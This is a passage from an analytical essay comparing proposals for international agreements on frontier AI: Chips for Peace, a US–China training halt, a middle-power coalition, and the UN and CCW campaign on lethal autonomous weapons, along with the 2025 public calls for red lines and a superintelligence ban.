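O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, puts more weight on what countries without frontier AI would receive. The title recalls President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of the agreement, and most states willing to follow its rules could join. Members would make three commitments:

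- Safety regulation: each government would hold the frontier AI developers on its territory to common standards against catastrophic risks.
- Benefit-sharing: the countries that gain most from AI would pay for programmes to spread its benefits, especially to members in the Global South.
- Non-proliferation: members would use export controls and computer security to keep dangerous systems away from non-members.

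Each government would write the standards into its own law. An international organisation would send inspectors, and members would also review one another. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to frontier chips and models.

The developer states would accept limits from the start, and an inspector could check whether a company had tested a model before releasing it. These obligations are more definite than a duty to pursue negotiations. But much of the standards' content is still missing because, as O'Keefe says, nobody knows how to solve all the safety problems.

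The promise to share benefits looks more like Article VI. A country in the Global South would regulate its companies and restrict trade with non-members as soon as it joined, but its rewards would depend on future AI profits and on how much the US Congress was willing to spend. O'Keefe acknowledges that some people in the Global South think similar IAEA programmes have fallen short, and wants the recipients to lead in saying what would attract them. Possible benefits include cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity and cash.

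These benefits differ in how easily a donor can take them back. O'Keefe warns that a country must not be able to leave the agreement and keep chips or model weights it received as a member. That requirement favours providing access over the internet, which a supplier can end at short notice, as Anthropic's suspension of two models in June 2026 showed. O'Keefe proposes no matching protection for a recipient whose donor stops paying. Cash and training for local engineers would be safer for the recipient, since nobody can take them back.

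O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, also acknowledges that the plan works best if private companies build frontier AI and their governments regulate them honestly. A government may instead go easy on a company it considers a national champion, or develop AI itself for military purposes. The threat of expulsion would do little to deter the United States, since the agreement depends on American chips and models. It would also deter other countries less if China developed a good supply of its own chips and sold them to expelled members.

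### A halt led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, wants the developer states to stop. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt until superintelligence can be built safely, which they think could take decades.

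| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |

The limit is a hundred times lower than the level at which Belfield would begin extra scrutiny. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 20 times as much training compute as the agreement would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous system, and because algorithms improve each year, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable system. For the second reason, they would also prohibit some research into algorithms.

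Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and monitor how their owners used them. Companies could keep running approved models they had already trained.

An executive council of the United States and China would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues say that this membership reflects who builds frontier AI and that a small council could change the rules quickly. They would consider adding states with great power or "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands and South Korea, unlike Kenya, could presumably use their positions in the chip supply chain to ask for a seat.

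A related draft gives smaller countries much more influence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is a companion to a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence and proposes a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and treaty members would elect the other ten for two-year terms. Each council member would have one vote, and a majority could order an inspection at short notice. Smaller countries should prefer this council, but the United States and China would have less reason to join a treaty that let other governments outvote them on inspections of American and Chinese laboratories.

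Both documents propose measures against countries that stay out. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once the two superpowers agree, partly for security and access to computing. They would pressure the rest with sanctions, visa bans and controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and would disrupt a superintelligence project if necessary. The If Anyone Builds It draft would deny non-members any AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence without supervision. Members would have 120 days to move into declared sites every group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together sold for about $500,000 in 2025.

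A halt of this kind largely avoids the weakness of Article VI, because the developer states would make the biggest sacrifice on the first day. Countries with no prospect of building frontier AI would get the restraint they wanted in exchange for accepting monitoring and giving up an option they could not afford.

The halt would later put other countries at a disadvantage, because American and Chinese companies would still have powerful models from before it and nobody else could legally train equally powerful ones. The NPT's cut-off date of 1967 gave five countries a similar advantage. The two-member council would probably also have the most influence over when development could resume. If Washington and Beijing decided after ten years that it was safe to continue, a country that disagreed would have no vote. It would also have no AI industry to bargain with, because it would have done no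 large training runs in that time.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The United States would have to give up its lead, and the halt would hurt industry and financial markets. They estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that if the United States and China both stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. The superpowers would therefore need other countries' cooperation. The signature of any state that could host the next leading developer would have some value, as West Germany's did in 1967 because it was able to build a bomb. But the superpowers might find it easier to refuse to sell such a state chips than to make concessions to it.

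### A coalition of middle powers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* assumes that the superpowers will not lead this effort. A middle power cannot win a race to superintelligence or stop it alone. It could ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its independence. The paper calls this the "Vassal's Wager" and considers it a bad bet, because an ally has little control over whether the superpower's own AI is safe.

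They propose that middle powers form a coalition whose members accept the limits they demand of others, under a system of checks like the one in MIRI's proposals. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. The proposal cites the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents for trade restrictions. If any country carried out dangerous research outside the system, all the members would respond together, in steps:

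1. Stronger export controls
2. Sanctions on particular targets
3. Broad embargoes
4. Complete economic isolation
5. In extreme cases force, which the agreement would treat as self-defence against an armed attack

The agreement would specify in advance the response to each kind of research. A superpower would then know what to expect and have no single country to blame. This would address the problem the Dutch government now faces over ASML's export licences.

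The coalition would begin work once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and at least 20 per cent of its population. Until then, a government could sign without giving a superpower much reason to retaliate. America's richer allies could easily meet the economic condition. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada produce more than a quarter of world output, but they have only about 9 per cent of the world's people. To meet the population condition, they would need India or several other populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

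Joining the coalition would require a much greater sacrifice than joining the nuclear ban treaty, whose members gave up weapons they did not have. With the United States and China outside the coalition, limits on imported AI services would restrict the products that members' hospitals, banks and software companies use. Accepting these limits would show that a government was serious, but it would have to defend the decision to voters before either superpower had given up anything. The weaker side would again make the first concession.

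The plan's proponents hope that the coalition would become more attractive as it grew, because each new member would add to the disadvantages of staying outside. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then have to give in. This could happen if Washington and Beijing both doubted that they could win. A critic of the plan has objected that a government expecting to reach superintelligence in two to five years might instead accept enormous economic losses for a chance at permanent dominance. The proponents agree that this is a reasonable concern and say it is why they included the right of self-defence. They think sanctions could at least slow the superpowers' programmes while members prepared a military deterrent.

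Force is the least believable step. Few middle powers have nuclear weapons, and bombing a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would mean attacking a country that does. An American president would probably doubt that Japan or Germany would attack, particularly while hosting American troops.

The same critic argues that the United States could also persuade the coalition's members to leave one at a time. The plan relies on members sharing the harm from retaliation, but the United States can negotiate with each of them separately and make leaving early attractive.

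Suppose a country loses 10 units from reduced AI trade because it belongs to the coalition, and another 20 from American tariffs (the numbers are invented). The United States offers to lift the tariffs and guarantee access to its best models, and that access is worth 15. The country would gain 45 units by leaving, so the coalition would have to threaten it with a penalty of more than 45. Carrying out that threat would also hurt the remaining members, each of which could expect its own American offer.

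The authors call this a good point and say they did not have time to address it in the first version. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, and argue that a coalition needs leaders who are deeply convinced of the danger. A prime minister who thought that an American superintelligence would in effect end the country's independence, even if everything went well, would not be tempted by any offer on tariffs or chips.

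This is a better answer than the penalties, but there is little sign that governments think this way yet. Most of those with leverage are asking for access to American AI. The plan can therefore change their bargaining position only if their leaders first change their minds about the risk.

| Proposal | What developer states give up at the start | What other members give up at the start | Who could punish a developer state |
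|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Unregulated training by their companies | The same | Chip suppliers, mostly American allies |
| Chips for Peace | Unregulated training, and money for other members | Unregulated training, and AI trade with non-members | The other members, by expelling it |
| US–China halt | All training above 10²⁴ FLOP | The chance to catch up | The other superpower |
| Middle-power coalition | Nothing, unless they join | Large training runs, and much of their AI trade with non-members | The coalition, through sanctions |

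The US–China halt is the only plan in which the punishing state would be about as strong as the state it had to punish. In the other plans, the punishing would be left to countries that depend on the United States for protection, technology or money.

### The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons can find and attack targets with varying degrees of independence from human control. A treaty on them would restrict one military use of AI but not the development of frontier models. It is still the closest current test of the ban model, because most governments want rules that leading military powers oppose. The campaigns also have people in common. Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when states adopted the nuclear ban treaty, later founded Lex International, an advocacy group for binding rules on autonomous weapons.

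The campaign has won every vote in the UN General Assembly by a wide margin. The first resolution, in 2023, received 152 votes in favour, and the second received 166, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 text in committee. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records 164 votes in favour, six against and seven abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by the campaign coalition, Stop Killer Robots.

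Support has therefore been broad but static, and the opposition has gained its most important member, the United States. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for a separate resolution on military AI in 2024, then voted against it in 2025 alongside Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. American diplomats objected that the later text could lead towards global governance of AI.

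The General Assembly cannot bind its members, so supporters took their demand for a treaty to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia, China and Israel, decide by consensus. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called a first step towards treaty talks.

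The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed completing negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia first blocked the agenda. Løvold (2026) describes how the main commitment then changed in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

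| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
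| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The final version postpones the decision on whether the instrument will be binding. Løvold writes for Lex International's newsletter and clearly wanted a treaty, but news agencies give a similar account of the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she accepted that others might view it less favorably.

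Non-nuclear states had a similar experience with Article VI, when the superpowers replaced the word "agreements" with "measures", but that article still included a duty to pursue negotiations. In Geneva, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" at all, and delegates said its officials had no instructions from Moscow to agree to talks of any kind. Supporters accepted the weaker text because decisions required consensus and the alternative was nothing. One diplomat told Reuters that a protocol was still possible and that the mandate was at least short.

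Supporters could now leave the convention and negotiate among themselves, as other governments did for landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Løvold thinks states serious about the problem will have to. They could probably produce a binding treaty within a few years, but without the United States, Russia or Israel.

A treaty banning autonomous weapons might have more practical effect than the nuclear ban. Many countries can afford armed drones, so members would give up weapons they might otherwise buy. For the same reason, some governments that vote for UN resolutions on the subject might hesitate to join. Five countries bordering Russia have left the landmine treaty, and they would be unlikely to give up autonomous weapons while Russia was free to use them.

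Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for discussing autonomous weapons for a fourteenth year. The same approach may be too slow for frontier AI, which would change many times over in a negotiation of that length.

### Calls for red lines and a ban on superintelligence

Two public appeals in autumn 2025 asked for broader limits on AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN that September, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, several other Nobel laureates, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. With less than a month until that deadline, governments have not reached an agreement.

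The Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence followed in October 2025. Hinton and Bengio also signed it, along with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry. So did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

Support from both sides of American politics could help, because the US government will decide much of what happens to frontier AI. But these signatories, including scientists and celebrities, spoke only for themselves, so campaigners cannot use their signatures to predict how any government would vote on a ban on superintelligence. The organisers of Austria's 2014 pledge on nuclear weapons could estimate votes for a treaty because governments had endorsed the pledge.
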